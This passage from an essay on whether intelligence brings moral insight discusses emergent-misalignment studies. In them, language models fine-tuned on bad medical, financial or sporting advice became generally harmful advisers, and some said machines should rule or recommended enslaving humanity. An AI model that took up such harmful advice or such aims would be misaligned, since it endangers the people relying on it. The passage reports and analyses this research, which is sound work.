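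The size of the effect is uncertain because the eight questions weren't a random sample, another language model graded the answers, and saying that machines should rule isn't the same as trying to bring it about. But later work has made the basic finding look more robust. In a version published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley's team reported that a newer model gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in much smaller models by training them on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. They also found it hard to confine a model's bad advice to medicine. A general tendency to give harmful advice was easier to learn, so they had to penalise the model for changing its answers on other subjects.

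This last result partly supports Heylighen, since it suggests that a model's values on different subjects are linked to each other, but not that they are linked to its intelligence.

### Models that have read what we think

Heylighen cites evidence that language models get better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves. A rationalist might welcome this as a sign that intelligence leads to moral insight. If a machine with no body, childhood or evolved sympathies concludes that cruelty is wrong, it may seem to have reached that conclusion by reason alone.

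A language model's condemnation of cruelty is weak evidence that reason leads to moral concern. The model has read millions of people saying that cruelty is wrong, and its developers have trained it on ratings from people who prefer decent answers. A more capable model would be better at learning what people think about cruelty and at producing the answers they reward, whether or not there was any moral truth to discover. Similarly, when an intelligent child raised as a Catholic becomes a Catholic adult, this doesn't show that reason leads to Catholicism.

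The same difficulty applies to bad conduct. If a model recommends enslaving humanity, it may have learned to do so from science fiction, so we can't conclude that a mind without human prejudices would want this. We also can't remove the influence by asking the model to set aside what it has read, because it learned to understand the request from the same reading.

A better experiment would test whether a highly capable agent acquires moral opinions when its training text and rewards contain none. Nobody has done this, and it may not be possible. Writers reveal what they value even in histories, recipes and repair manuals, so removing all moral opinions might leave little text to train on. Training the agent entirely by trial and error would avoid this problem, but its designers would still have to decide what to reward. If they rewarded it for winning games and it showed no concern for its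 opponents, a Kantian could say that it was good at games but was not a rational being.
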